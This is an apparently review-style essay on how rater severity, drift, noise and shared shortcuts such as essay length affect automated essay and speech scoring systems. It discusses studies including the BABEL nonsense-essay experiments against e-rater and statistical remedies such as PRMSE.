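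Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to the summaries from each source because a single model that included the source as a facet could not be estimated. Separate fits generally produce separate scales, as Uto and Aramaki note, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't describe aligning the 19 scales. Some of the changes in the ranking could therefore come from differences between the scales. They call the analysis a proof of concept, which seems right, but it does show that the choice between raw and adjusted scores can decide which system looks best.

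Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also remark that rater effects may be a smaller problem in large testing programs, which employ very large pools of trained raters, many of them long-term. They cite research that found few large rater effects in such pools. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* supports this by comparing 644,670 scores by 1,329 raters with experts' scores for the same short answers. Differences between raters accounted for relatively little of the variation in accuracy. The response itself mattered more, because some responses were harder to score. One severe rater hardly changes the expected label in a pool of that size, but with 15 raters, or 38 from an online marketplace, a few unusual raters can affect a good share of the labels.

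### Drift

Severity, treated so far as a fixed trait of the rater, can change over time. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews several studies in which it did. In one, by Congdon and McQueen (2000), the severity of trained raters in a large assessment changed from one rating day to the next over seven days.

Park also simulated drift and found that changes in severity barely affected how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into score categories. Changes in how well raters told good essays from bad reduced accuracy more. This is probably because the models Park used estimate each rater's severity and can adjust for a shift in it, but no model can recover a distinction the rater failed to make. An engine trained on raw labels doesn't adjust for severity, so drift in severity could affect it more than Park's finding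 suggests.

Suppose a program collects labels for three months, with the same number and quality of essays each month. Its raters follow the rubric in the first month, score half a point too high in the second and a full point too high in the third. The engine's input includes the essay but not the date, so it learns the average standard of the three months and scores every essay half a point too high.

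Developers usually test an engine on a random share of the scored essays, held out from training. This will not reveal the problem, because the held-out essays come from the same three months in the same proportions. Their labels, like the training labels, are half a point too high on average, so the engine's average error against them is zero. The drift appears only as extra scatter, with a variance of about 0.17. Ordinary random error had a variance of 0.5 in the earlier worked example, so a developer could easily mistake this scatter for rater noise.

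If the essay topic also changes every month, even the scatter disappears, because the engine can learn each month's standard along with the topic. This is the same problem as in the earlier case, where severe raters score all the essays on one topic.

Splitting the data by date is a better test. An engine trained on the first two months would score essays a quarter of a point too high. The labels in the third month are a full point too high, so the engine would look 0.75 points too strict. The developer can see that something has changed, but can't tell whether the raters became more generous or students improved in some way the engine fails to pick up. The same ambiguity comes up after launch. The engine's standard stays fixed while the raters' standard keeps changing, so a fall in agreement between them may be due to the raters.

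Rescoring old essays can show whether the raters' standards have shifted. The program takes a sample of essays from the first month, mixes them into the third month's queue without identifying them as old, and compares the new scores with the original ones. The essays are the same, so a consistent difference must come from the raters. In the example, essays that averaged 3.0 the first time would average 4.0 the second. If the differences between the two scores have a standard deviation of one point, 100 essays are enough to estimate the average shift to within about 0.2 points. But the sample has to be random. Essays chosen for their top marks will tend to score lower the second time even if the raters' standards haven't changed, because some of those marks were lucky.

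Planted expert-scored responses work similarly and can be used continuously. The article on 1,329 raters found that they did not collectively become more or less accurate over time, though individuals varied considerably from day to day. This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence against a large shared drift in that program. Accuracy was measured as the absolute distance from the expert's score, so a pool that went from slightly harsh to generous by the same amount would have looked steady. Time was also counted from each rater's first day, not by calendar date.

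The Rasch model can also be extended to detect drift. Winsteps' *Essays.txt*, an example analysis for the Facets software, uses essays from an Advanced Placement English exam and includes the grading session as a facet. It reports interactions between reader and session, which would reveal a reader who was stricter in one session than in others. But if each session had its own essays and all the readers became stricter together, the model would attribute the lower scores to worse essays.

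### Drift in an agent evaluation program

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, encountered this problem in real data when they studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, using a rubric that covered things like pauses, interruptions and frozen video. The firm wanted to know whether the agent was improving.

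The trend in the agent's raw scores was effectively zero, at 0.002 standard deviations a month. But the mix of reviewers had changed. Reviewer A scored part of every batch, and a stricter reviewer, B, joined in late May and scored about half of each batch from then on. Within the same batches, B scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than A. After adjusting for the reviewers' severity, the agent's scores rose by 0.10 standard deviations a month and by 0.53 over the whole period, so B's arrival had hidden nearly all of the improvement.

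Their data also show that a single severity value can be a rough summary. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on response delays but only 0.13 stricter on the structure of the conversation. B was more lenient on critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of interviews compared with A's 5.0%. The two differed most where the rubric required a judgment of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and mostly agreed on whether something had happened, such as the video freezing. The overall gap also varied, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared, which is more than chance would readily explain. Zhang and Esposito add that the same precautions apply to language models used as judges, whose severity may change with the version.

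As a check, Zhang and Esposito looked at A's scores alone, which need no adjustment for the mix of reviewers, and found that they still rose by 0.12 a month. The change of reviewers therefore can't explain the trend, but A and B may both have become more generous over the summer, which would produce the same scores as a better agent. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this and assume that the reviewers' standards held steady, which they think is plausible because the rubric didn't change.

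Some evidence from outside the reviews also suggests an improvement. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This can't confirm the size of the improvement, and the mix of candidates was changing at the same time. Including some of the March recordings in an August batch without telling the reviewers would test the assumption directly.

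### Departures common to the whole pool

The problem with common drift arises because quality and severity enter the Rasch formula only as a difference, θ − λ. Adding 1 to every rater's severity and every essay's quality leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The data therefore cannot fix the zero point, so analysts set it by convention, for example by making the average severity zero. A rater with λ = 0 is then as strict as the average rater, who may be stricter than the rubric. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge this limit, writing that they cannot say whether reviewer A or reviewer B is "right" about the agent.

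A constant error of this kind doesn't change the ranking of essays, though it can affect whether someone near the pass mark passes. A shortcut that raters share does change the ranking. Suppose raters A and B in the table above both give an extra point to long essays. B is still one point below A on the essays they both scored, so the estimates of their severity don't change. The extra point goes into θ, the estimated quality of the long essays. An engine trained on adjusted scores, as Uto and Okano propose, would learn to give the extra point too. In the notation used earlier, the adjustment removes much of d_r(x) but doesn't change s(x).

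The model can even single out a rater who follows the rubric. Suppose nine raters out of ten add a point to long essays, the tenth follows the rubric, and half of the essays are long. The tenth rater's scores will average half a point below everyone else's, so the model will rank that rater as the most severe in the pool. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure for possible retraining. Here, that rule would flag the only rater who was applying the rubric, and retraining that rater to score like the others would increase agreement while making the scores less faithful to the rubric.

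## Spoken English responses scored by ordinary raters and by expert panels

A developer could train the model on better scores instead of adjusting those from ordinary raters. In *Using exemplar responses for training and evaluating automated speech scoring systems*, Loukina, Zechner and colleagues (2018) tested whether this helps on recordings from a large test of English proficiency.

Test takers had 45 seconds or a minute to answer each question, such as what their favorite food was and why. Raters gave each response a single score from 1 to 4, using a rubric that covered delivery (pronunciation and fluency), language use (vocabulary and grammar) and content. The set scored by ordinary raters had 683,694 responses to six types of question, and most had only one rater. A second rater independently scored a random 8.5% of the responses in this set, and the two raters' scores correlated at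 just 0.59.

The second set had 16,527 "exemplars", which the testing program used to train and monitor its raters. In most cases two raters had given the response the same score, and several experts had then reviewed it. The set included only responses on which all the experts agreed. Loukina and colleagues sampled it so that each score was as common in it as in the ordinary set.

A speech recognizer transcribed the responses, and software computed 77 features from the audio and transcripts, including speaking rate, pause length and word frequency. None of the features measured content. Loukina and colleagues then fitted seven kinds of model, from linear regression to a small neural network, to each of three training sets: the ordinary responses, the exemplars, and a random sample of ordinary responses as small as the exemplar set. They held out a third of the ordinary responses and a quarter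 of the exemplars for testing. For linear regression, the correlations between machine and human scores were as follows:

| Training set | Training responses per question type | Tested on ordinary responses | Tested on exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all | 77,444 | 0.653 | 0.793 |
| Ordinary, small sample | 2,066 | 0.633 | 0.771 |
| Exemplars | 2,065 | 0.641 | 0.790 |

Changing the test set raised the correlation by about 0.14, whichever set the model was trained on. Changing the training set changed it by at most 0.02. Loukina and colleagues had expected the exemplars to produce a better model, but training on all the ordinary responses worked just as well, even when the model was tested on the exemplars. The other kinds of model gave similar results.

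### Why the noise mattered only in testing

Random errors in the labels average out in training, but a test compares each prediction with the label for a single response, so random errors in those labels lower the model's measured accuracy.

If raters' errors are random, the correlation of 0.59 between raters means that about 41% of the variance in single scores is error. Uto shows that even a perfect model's correlation with such labels can't exceed the square root of their reliability, here √0.59, or 0.77. Dividing the observed 0.653 by 0.77 gives about 0.85 as the model's correlation with error-free scores. Random error is therefore large enough to explain the whole rise from 0.65 to 0.79.

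The correlation of 0.79 is lower than the 0.85, even though the exemplars were clear cases. The experts' use of whole numbers or the different mix of responses may explain this. The correlations also can't rule out that the experts applied a somewhat different standard from the ordinary raters.

This is the best evidence in the scoring literature that random rater error averages out when a model is trained. The errors came from real raters in a working program, whereas many experiments on noisy labels add artificial errors. The labels were also very noisy, and Loukina and colleagues could test the models on cleaner labels. Models of the same kind trained on the two sets produced nearly the same scores for individual responses, with correlations that averaged 0.98 and never fell below 0.95.

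More training data narrowed the gap between models trained on ordinary responses and those trained on exemplars, but with diminishing returns. Loukina and colleagues pooled the question types and tested linear regression on exemplars. With 1,000 training responses, it reached 0.741 when trained on ordinary responses and 0.771 when trained on exemplars. With 12,390, the figures were 0.781 and 0.793. Using all 464,664 ordinary training responses raised the first figure only to 0.785. The remaining gap of 0.008 is tiny, but more data of the same kind seems unlikely to close it.

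One model, a linear support vector regression, did somewhat worse on the exemplars when trained on ordinary responses (0.767 against 0.782). It isn't fitted by ordinary least squares, so the algebra of averaging doesn't strictly apply to it. The experiment did not include large neural networks, which can memorize individual labels.

### How far the result reaches

The exemplars have more reliable labels than the ordinary responses, but they are also clearer responses. The program usually picked them from responses on which two raters had agreed, which left out many that are hard to judge. A model could therefore do better on the exemplars even if their labels were no more reliable. To separate the two effects, the experts would have had to rescore a random sample of ordinary responses, including the difficult ones.

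Models that weren't trained on the raters' scores can also do better on a test set of this kind. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared essay scores from prompted language models with human scores. In one comparison, the rank correlation was 0.687 on essays where the human raters agreed and 0.525 where they didn't. In another, the correlations were 0.659 and 0.642, so the difference varies a lot.

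Models may also depart most from human judgment on the hard cases. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French essays, found that when raters disagreed, models still relied on linguistic features, while the raters seemed to use other information as well. A test set of clear cases would miss much of that difference.

The way the program picked exemplars also weakens the contrast between experts and ordinary raters. If two raters gave a response a 3 and the experts confirmed it, its label is the same in either training set. Suppose ordinary raters often gave fast talkers an extra point and the experts objected. Those responses would be more likely to drop out of the pool than to become exemplars with corrected scores. The experiment is therefore a good test of removing inconsistent labels, but a weaker test of having experts overrule the raters.

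Experts and ordinary raters could also share a departure from the rubric. The program trained its raters with exemplars, so they learned the scale partly from the experts' decisions. If the experts gave too much credit for a confident delivery, the raters would probably learn to do so too. Models trained on either group's ratings would then make the same error, and their scores would still match the exemplars well.

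The choice of features also limits the result. If ordinary raters paid too little attention to content and the experts gave it full weight, a model with no measure of content could hardly learn the difference. The near-identical predictions suggest that both groups gave similar weight to what the features measured, such as speed and pausing. They are much weaker evidence of how either group judged the quality of an answer.

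Loukina and colleagues also examined 80 ordinary responses that linear regression had scored especially badly, 20 at each score level. Inconsistent human scoring explained 25 of the errors, and poor speech recognition probably contributed to another 18. The model scored 15 of the other 37 responses too high. Most of these were responses that a human had scored 1, with intelligible words or short grammatical stretches but no coherent meaning. The model scored another nine too low, and these had clear, relevant content but halting speech. In these 24 cases the human raters seem to have followed the rubric better than the model did, so the model's mistakes didn't come from the raters.

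Newer models that read the transcript or listen to the audio directly may rely too heavily on surface features as well. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, trained one model of each kind on scored responses from English learners. The number of words spoken had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human scores and 0.87 with the text model's scores. Speaking time had a correlation of 0.45 with human scores and 0.71 with the audio model's scores.

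Gao and colleagues treat a gap of this kind as a sign of a shortcut, but part of it could come from the removal of random error, which weakens the human scores' correlation with word count. If the reliability of the human scores were about 0.57, random error alone could account for the text model's whole gap. A better reason to suspect a shortcut is that a language model without this training agreed with the human scores about equally well (0.755 against 0.758), while its correlation with word count was only 0.73. The trained model apparently relied on length more than was necessary for that level of agreement.

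### Estimating agreement with the true score

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, show how to allow for noisy test labels with PRMSE, which compares the machine score M with the true score T:

PRMSE = 1 − E[(M − T)²] / var(T)

Nobody can observe T for a single response, but the differences between raters make it possible to estimate both parts of the fraction. When two raters score every response, the calculation has three steps:

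1. Take half the average squared difference between the two raters' scores. This is the error variance of one rating, and half of it is the error variance of the two-rater average.
2. Subtract the error variance of the average from the variance of the two-rater averages. This leaves var(T).
3. Subtract the same amount from the average squared gap between the machine score and the two-rater average. This leaves E[(M − T)²].

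Here is an invented example in which a careful pair of raters and a noisier pair score the same responses, and the machine scores don't change:

| | Careful raters | Noisier raters |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared difference between raters | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Error variance of the two-rater average | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Variance of the two-rater averages | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Estimated var(T) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
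| Squared gap, machine and two-rater average | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Estimated squared gap, machine and true score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| R² (no correction for rater error) | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| PRMSE | 0.80 | 0.80 |

R² is the same kind of measure as PRMSE, but it uses observed human scores instead of true scores, so it drops when the raters are noisier, even if the machine hasn't changed. For the speech-scoring model, R² against single ratings would be about 0.43 (the square of 0.653), while PRMSE would be about 0.72 if the raters' errors were random.

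Loukina and colleagues checked the method on 10,000 simulated responses with known correct scores. They created groups of raters whose scores correlated with each other at 0.40 to 0.80, depending on the group. One scoring system's R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 across the groups, while its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the known value of 0.80. Comparing machine–human agreement with human–human agreement, a common remedy for noisy labels, still ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones when their test labels came from different raters.

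Loukina and colleagues advise having at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses scored twice to estimate PRMSE, though 500 may be enough if the raters' scores correlate above 0.65. The number of responses scored twice matters, not their percentage of the total. With only 100 such responses and poor agreement between raters, some estimates were around 1.6, which is impossible for a true PRMSE. Casabianca and colleagues note that there is no accepted minimum PRMSE for approving a system.

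### What the true score leaves out

T averages the scores of many such raters, so it equals the score the rubric warrants only if their errors cancel. The errors cancel in the simulation because, apart from rounding and the limits of the scale, each simulated rater's score is the correct score plus a random error.

If both raters add a point for fast speech, the difference between their scores doesn't change, so the extra point becomes part of T. Suppose var(T) was 0.50 before, half of the speakers are fast, and speed is unrelated to quality. Adding the point raises var(T) to 0.75. A machine that followed the rubric perfectly would differ from T by one point on half of the responses, so its average squared gap would be 0.50 and its PRMSE only 0.33. Raising all its scores by half a point, to match the raters' average, would increase its PRMSE to 0.67. A machine that also gave fast speakers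 the extra point would have a PRMSE of 1.

With enough raters, a true score in this sense is almost directly observable. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used 140 English speeches, each scored by about 80 trained raters. Two raters' scores correlated at only 0.39 on average, but the 80-rater average had a reliability of 0.98. The raters judged how well a speaker would communicate with other non-native speakers, not how native the speaker sounded. If they had judged nativeness, their average could have been just as reliable, but the speeches would have had different true scores.

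### Experienced, new and untrained raters

An evaluator can also compare the machine's scores with those of different kinds of raters. Powers, Escoffery and Duchnowski (2015), in *Validating Automated Essay Scoring*, compared automated essay scores with scores from experienced and untrained raters, and called the approach a modest refinement of the "gold standard". This is sensible because agreement with experienced raters is better evidence that the machine scores well than agreement with untrained ones.

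However, the machine's scores may correlate better with experienced raters' scores because those raters follow the rubric more closely, or only because they are more consistent. Suppose the two groups' average scores would be the same for each response, and the machine's correlation with those averages is 0.85. If a single score has a reliability of 0.7 among experienced raters and 0.5 among untrained ones, the machine's correlations with single scores will be 0.71 and 0.60. Dividing each by the square root of the reliability gives 0.85 for both. A difference that remained after this correction would suggest that the two groups were judging the responses differently.

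Experience may matter less than training and selection. *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (2016) compared 16 expert raters with 14 newly trained ones who had passed an accuracy test. The two groups' scores had similar averages, spread, reliability and correlations with other measures. The test had screened out the weaker trainees, so the result doesn't apply to newcomers in general.

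Larry Davis's study of speaking-test raters, in a 2014 report from the language-education foundation TIRF, suggests that consistent scores do not prove raters are using the rubric. The raters were experienced teachers who, before training, had not seen the rubric and had only some example responses to guide them. Their scores were still as internally consistent as those on typical operational tests. Training brought their scores closer to one another and to established reference scores. With further experience, their scoring patterns hardly changed, but their agreement with the reference scores rose somewhat.

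## Essay length as a shortcut shared by raters and models

Length is an easy standard for raters to share, because they can see it before reading a word. Les Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* (2012), argued that agreement on short timed essays, whether between two raters or between a rater and a machine, is largely a function of length. Perelman, who directed writing programs at MIT, put together these figures:

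| Time allowed | Variance in scores that length predicts | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| 1 hour | about 20% | 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |

The data came from three research reports by the College Board, which runs the SAT, from a 2010 study by Milo Beckman, and from essays Perelman had collected at MIT. Perelman also cites Norton (1990), who studied untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words and found that length predicted only 1.7% of the variance in grades. Perelman's explanation is that when students write in a hurry on a subject they have barely thought about, their essays differ in little besides length.

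The trend is suggestive, but the studies differ in students, topics and word limits as well as time. A word limit by itself lowers the correlation, because nearly everyone then writes about the same amount, so the drop doesn't prove that raters of longer papers have stopped rewarding length.

The developers of e-rater, ETS's scoring engine, accept much of the factual claim. In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) write that a system that scored essays by length alone could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, and add, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." They concluded that developers need better evidence than agreement on single essays, while Perelman concluded that the short timed essay is a bad test and that machines should not score it.

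### How length enters e-rater

The version of e-rater that Attali and Burstein describe adds up ten weighted features. Essay length still affects the score, even though none of the features is a word count and the developers say they took great care to keep them relatively independent of length.

The organization feature counts the parts of an essay, such as a thesis, main points and supporting ideas, up to the number in a standard five-paragraph essay. The development feature is the average length of those parts. These two features generally had the highest weights, and multiplying them gives roughly the number of words. Perelman says that in 2008 Attali and Powers found they could replace both features with the word count.

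The error features also depend on length, though less obviously. They add one to the number of errors, so that essays without errors don't all get the same value, and then divide by the number of words. Two error-free essays of 100 and 400 words therefore get error rates of 1/100 and 1/400, and the longer one looks four times as accurate.

### The BABEL essays

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates, including Beckman, built a program to exploit such features. The Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator takes up to three keywords and produces nonsense that looks grammatical and contains many rare words. One essay on theater includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." The group built the program over four weekly meetings, and all four scoring engines they could access gave its essays high scores.

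*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports the scores e-rater gave to 38 computer-generated essays submitted through a paid practice site for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE). To get longer essays, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. On a scale of 1 to 6, all 38 essays scored at least 4, and 16 scored 6. Of those 16, 14 had between 950 and 999 words. These counts don't isolate the effect of length, because the essays also contained many rare words and some equally long ones may have scored lower.

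BABEL proves that e-rater could give top marks to meaningless text. It is weaker evidence that e-rater inherited a fault from its raters, who are unlikely to have given nonsense a 6. In ordinary student essays, long paragraphs and unusual words go with high scores partly because the students who write them usually make sense. An engine that doesn't measure whether an essay makes sense can therefore give a high score to nonsense with the same features.

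ETS researchers responded by building a detector. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor report that e-rater can flag BABEL essays without harming a large set of good-faith ones, though they acknowledge that BABEL is only one way to game a scoring engine. Perelman answered that no student could run BABEL in an exam, but that students can memorize rare words and pad their paragraphs. The newer e-rater still gave BABEL essays middling to high scores, including almost entirely 5s on one type of task. In the real GRE, at least one trained rater also reads each essay, which should stop outright gibberish but perhaps not moderate padding.

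### Length as a legitimate sign of quality

Reasons, examples and answers to objections all take words. A student with 25 minutes and a well-developed argument will usually write more than one who runs out of things to say, so even raters who apply a rubric perfectly will tend to give longer essays higher scores. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) found that a program detected substantially more argument components in longer essays. This is expected if longer essays contain more argument, but it also means that a feature designed to capture argument can act as a word count.

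Deane (2013) gave a related defense of the features e-rater measures, arguing that students who produce text fluently have more attention left for argument and audience. Fluency, which shows up as length, is therefore part of writing skill on this view. Perelman objects that the research behind this claim mostly tested schoolchildren on exercises of 12 or 15 minutes, and that later studies dealt mainly with handwriting and spelling. He argues that a test that rewards length is partly a typing test when students write at a keyboard.

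Attali and Burstein had data on almost 2,000 students who had written on two topics. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the average of two human raters. So e-rater measures something stable about the writer, which is evidence against its scores being mere artifacts. But length alone could also produce stable scores, because a fast typist is fast on both topics.

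A high correlation between length and score is therefore ambiguous. Longer essays may earn credit both for the ideas they contain and for length itself, and only the credit for length departs from the rubric.

### Telling the two apart

The most direct way to test whether raters reward length is to compare their scores on long and short essays of equal quality. Suppose several essays deserve a 4 under the rubric, according to carefully produced reference scores. If raters average 4.4 on the long ones and 3.9 on the short ones, they are rewarding length itself.

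Errors in the reference scores can make raters appear to reward length even when they don't. Suppose quality and length each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.6, raters ignore length completely, and the reference scores have a reliability of 0.8. Regressing the raters' scores on the reference score and length gives weights of 0.72 and 0.17, respectively. Length gets a positive weight because it carries some information about quality that the noisy reference scores lack. Averaging more expert readings of each essay reduces the problem, but doesn't help if the experts also favor long essays.

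*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) reports that human scores correlated at 0.73 with essay length, and still at 0.64 after controlling for scores from large language models that had seen no scored examples. The remaining correlation does not establish that raters rewarded length itself, because the models' scores may have missed much of the quality that goes with length. Their median correlation with the human scores was only 0.53.

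Another method is to change an essay's length without changing its content. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did this with 545 short answers to questions about workplace and classroom dilemmas. In their system, a language model looks for signs of skills such as collaboration, and a regression fitted to human ratings turns these into a score from 1 to 5. Each answer went through the system again with extra text at the end:

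| Text added | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |
| A statement of the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 66 | 3.28 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer and had no effect on the score. Duplicating the answer lowered the score slightly, which is defensible because pointless repetition makes an answer less clear. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with a 2025 experiment by Ravindran and Choi, in which duplicating the text inflated an engine's scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6. That engine was built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

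The system's features describe skills and contain little information about length, which probably explains its resistance. The result may not apply to essays, since the answers were short and the raters were not judging writing.

Padding tests of this kind show how a model responds to added length, but not whether it learned that response from raters. To check, a developer could also send the original and padded versions to different raters, assigned at random. If both the raters and the model score the padded version higher, the model could have inherited the shortcut. If only the model does, the problem is in its features or training. The test can also be run in reverse, with an editor removing repetition but keeping every point. Perelman mentions a naturally short text, the 271-word Gettysburg Address. Several early engines gave it only 2s and 3s, according to Mark Shermis, an advocate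 of automated scoring.

A developer can also check whether essay length predicts how well the same students write elsewhere. If it does, length carries information about their ability. The check is most useful if the other writing is untimed and its graders have no reason to reward length. Attali and Burstein cite a 2002 study that compared essay scores with indicators of writing outside the test. E-rater's scores correlated somewhat less strongly with those indicators than human scores did.

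### Weights chosen by writing experts

If fitting an engine to raters' scores gives too much weight to length, experts could set the weights instead. Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005), in *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, tried this for the U.S. National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). They used two essays by each of 1,255 eighth-graders, fitting the engines to the essays of 250 students and testing them on those of the other 1,005.

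Two committees of five writing experts each divided 100 points among the dimensions that e-rater measures. Before they learned how e-rater measured each dimension, both committees gave between 63 and 71 points to organization, development and topical content. In the version of e-rater with fitted weights, those dimensions counted for 20 or 21 points, while length, grammar, usage, mechanics and style together counted for about 70. The experts noted that the NAEP rubrics did not explicitly mention length.

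ETS had fixed this version's 30 points for length in advance rather than deriving them from the raters' scores. The figure was a common default meant to keep length from dominating, and regression set only the other weights. Bennett and Ben-Simon also included an older e-rater that used statistics alone to select both its features and their weights.

Committee 1 then saw the fitted weights and moved toward them, settling on 19 points for length, while Committee 2, which did not see them, settled on 2. Each table cell gives the figures for the two essay topics, and "other NAEP writing" means the students' results on different topics with different raters.

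| Scores from | Correlation with length | Correlation with a human rater | Exact agreement with a human rater | Correlation with other NAEP writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 0.57, 0.66 | 0.78, 0.87 | 59%, 63% | 0.52, 0.56 |
| Older e-rater, statistics only | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.66, 0.69 | 43%, 48% | 0.46, 0.47 |
| Newer e-rater, fitted weights | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.67, 0.72 | 41%, 50% | 0.49, 0.53 |
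| Newer e-rater, committee 1 | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.66, 0.73 | 39%, 44% | 0.49, 0.53 |
| Newer e-rater, committee 2 | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.59, 0.68 | 35%, 37% | 0.44, 0.52 |

Exact agreement was 2 and 6 percentage points lower with committee 1's weights than with the fitted weights, and 6 and 13 points lower with committee 2's. On four new topics, the version with committee 2's weights matched the human score 21–25% of the time, compared with 44–52% for the fitted version.

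In return, NAEP would have had weights that writing experts could defend and openly debate. But neither committee's version was more accurate than the fitted one on the study's only outside measure of writing. *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Ben-Simon and Bennett, 2007), the published version of the study, recommends starting from the fitted weights and letting experts adjust them only somewhat.

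The expert weights also didn't remove the influence of length. Committee 1 cut length's direct weight from 30 to 19 points, but the correlation with length rose because the committee moved points to organization and development, which largely duplicate the word count. Committee 2 gave length almost no weight, yet its version's scores still correlated more strongly with length than the human rater's did. Random error in the human scores can't explain the gap, since correcting for it would raise their correlations with length only to about 0.65 and 0.71, still below those of every version of e-rater.

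These figures allow a rough check of Perelman's claim that length explains most of the agreement between scores. If two human raters had only length in common, their scores would correlate at about 0.32 on one topic and 0.44 on the other, far below the actual 0.78 and 0.87. Among essays of equal length, the actual raters' scores would still correlate at about 0.67 and 0.77. For the fitted e-rater and a human rater, the correlation drops from 0.67 and 0.72 across all essays to about 0.43 and 0.41 among essays of equal length. So the claim seems wrong for pairs of human raters in this study, but fairly close to the truth for e-rater and a human rater.

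The last column of the table supports the defense of length. Committee 1's version correlated at 0.87 with length, and it predicted students' scores on other NAEP writing almost as well as a human rater's scores did. Length must therefore carry information about whatever NAEP's writing scores measure. But NAEP's raters also scored the other essays and may have rewarded length there too. Typing speed also correlated with the human scores, at 0.44 and 0.49, which fits Perelman's worry about typing tests but could also mean that stronger students type faster.

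The experts also rescored 60 essays per topic on which their committee's version of e-rater and the human rater had strongly disagreed. They saw both scores without knowing which was which. Committee 2's scores correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 with the human rater's, but only at 0.28 and 0.36 with its own e-rater version's. This test is harsh on e-rater because Bennett and Ben-Simon picked the essays for its unusual scores. The experts' comments are more informative. They noted that some essays merely copied or restated the question, and e-rater had apparently scored these higher than the human rater had. These essays amount to unplanned tests of whether a scorer rewards padding, which the human raters passed.

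### Neural engines trained on human scores

Newer engines take the essay text itself as input, so nobody can look up how much weight they give to length. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, studied such models without inspecting their internals. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on human scores for about 12,700 essays on each of three topics, with separate models for Expression and Conventions. The models' QWK with the human scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.89.

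They then measured 61 observable features of every essay, including response length, sentence length, vocabulary and counts of certain key phrases, and trained a second model to predict DeBERTa's scores from these features alone. On new essays, this model explained 81–95% of the variance in DeBERTa's scores. None of the features measures whether an argument is sound, so any effect of soundness that is unrelated to them can account for at most 5–19% of the variance.

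As Hemenway and Wolfe note, this doesn't prove that DeBERTa uses those features. A model that judged arguments would give similar scores if good arguments usually came with varied vocabulary and enough sentences. Testing whether the model relies on surface features more than its raters did would require checking how well the same features predict the human scores, after allowing for random error.

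The models for Expression and Conventions also shared 75–90% of their 20 most important features. Halo in the raters' scores could produce this overlap, but so could students who are good at both. Features that matched the rubric accounted for 90–95% of the top features' importance for Expression but only 12–18% for Conventions. One researcher did the matching without independent checks, and the features measured grammar only crudely, so the low figure isn't strong evidence against the Conventions model.

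Language models that score essays without training on human scores can't have learned the habits of the raters who gave those scores. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, such models' scores had a median correlation of 0.42 with essay length, compared with 0.73 for the human scores. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) found that in 11 of 12 setups, the longer the essay, the lower small models scored it relative to human raters. Researchers have reported the opposite pattern, a preference for long answers, in large models judging chatbot replies.

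*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that human scores correlated with length at 0.71 on one large set of essays, while the model's scores correlated with it only weakly. It concludes that the model followed the rubric more closely and avoided the human tendency to confuse length with quality. That is possible, but the correlation would also be weak if the model failed to notice how well long essays developed their ideas. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* reports that, across seven topics, models and raters agreed best where human scores depended least on length. Either explanation would produce that pattern, and choosing between them would require essays whose quality had been established independently of both the raters and the models.

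## Ratings of classroom teaching

Raters agree much less about lessons than about essays. In the NAEP study, human scores for the same essay correlated at 0.78 or 0.87, depending on the topic. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) reports that the correlation between two raters of mathematics lessons ranged from 0.19 to 0.47 across the rubric's 13 items. When raters agree this little, it is hard to use their scores to tell a good model from a bad one.

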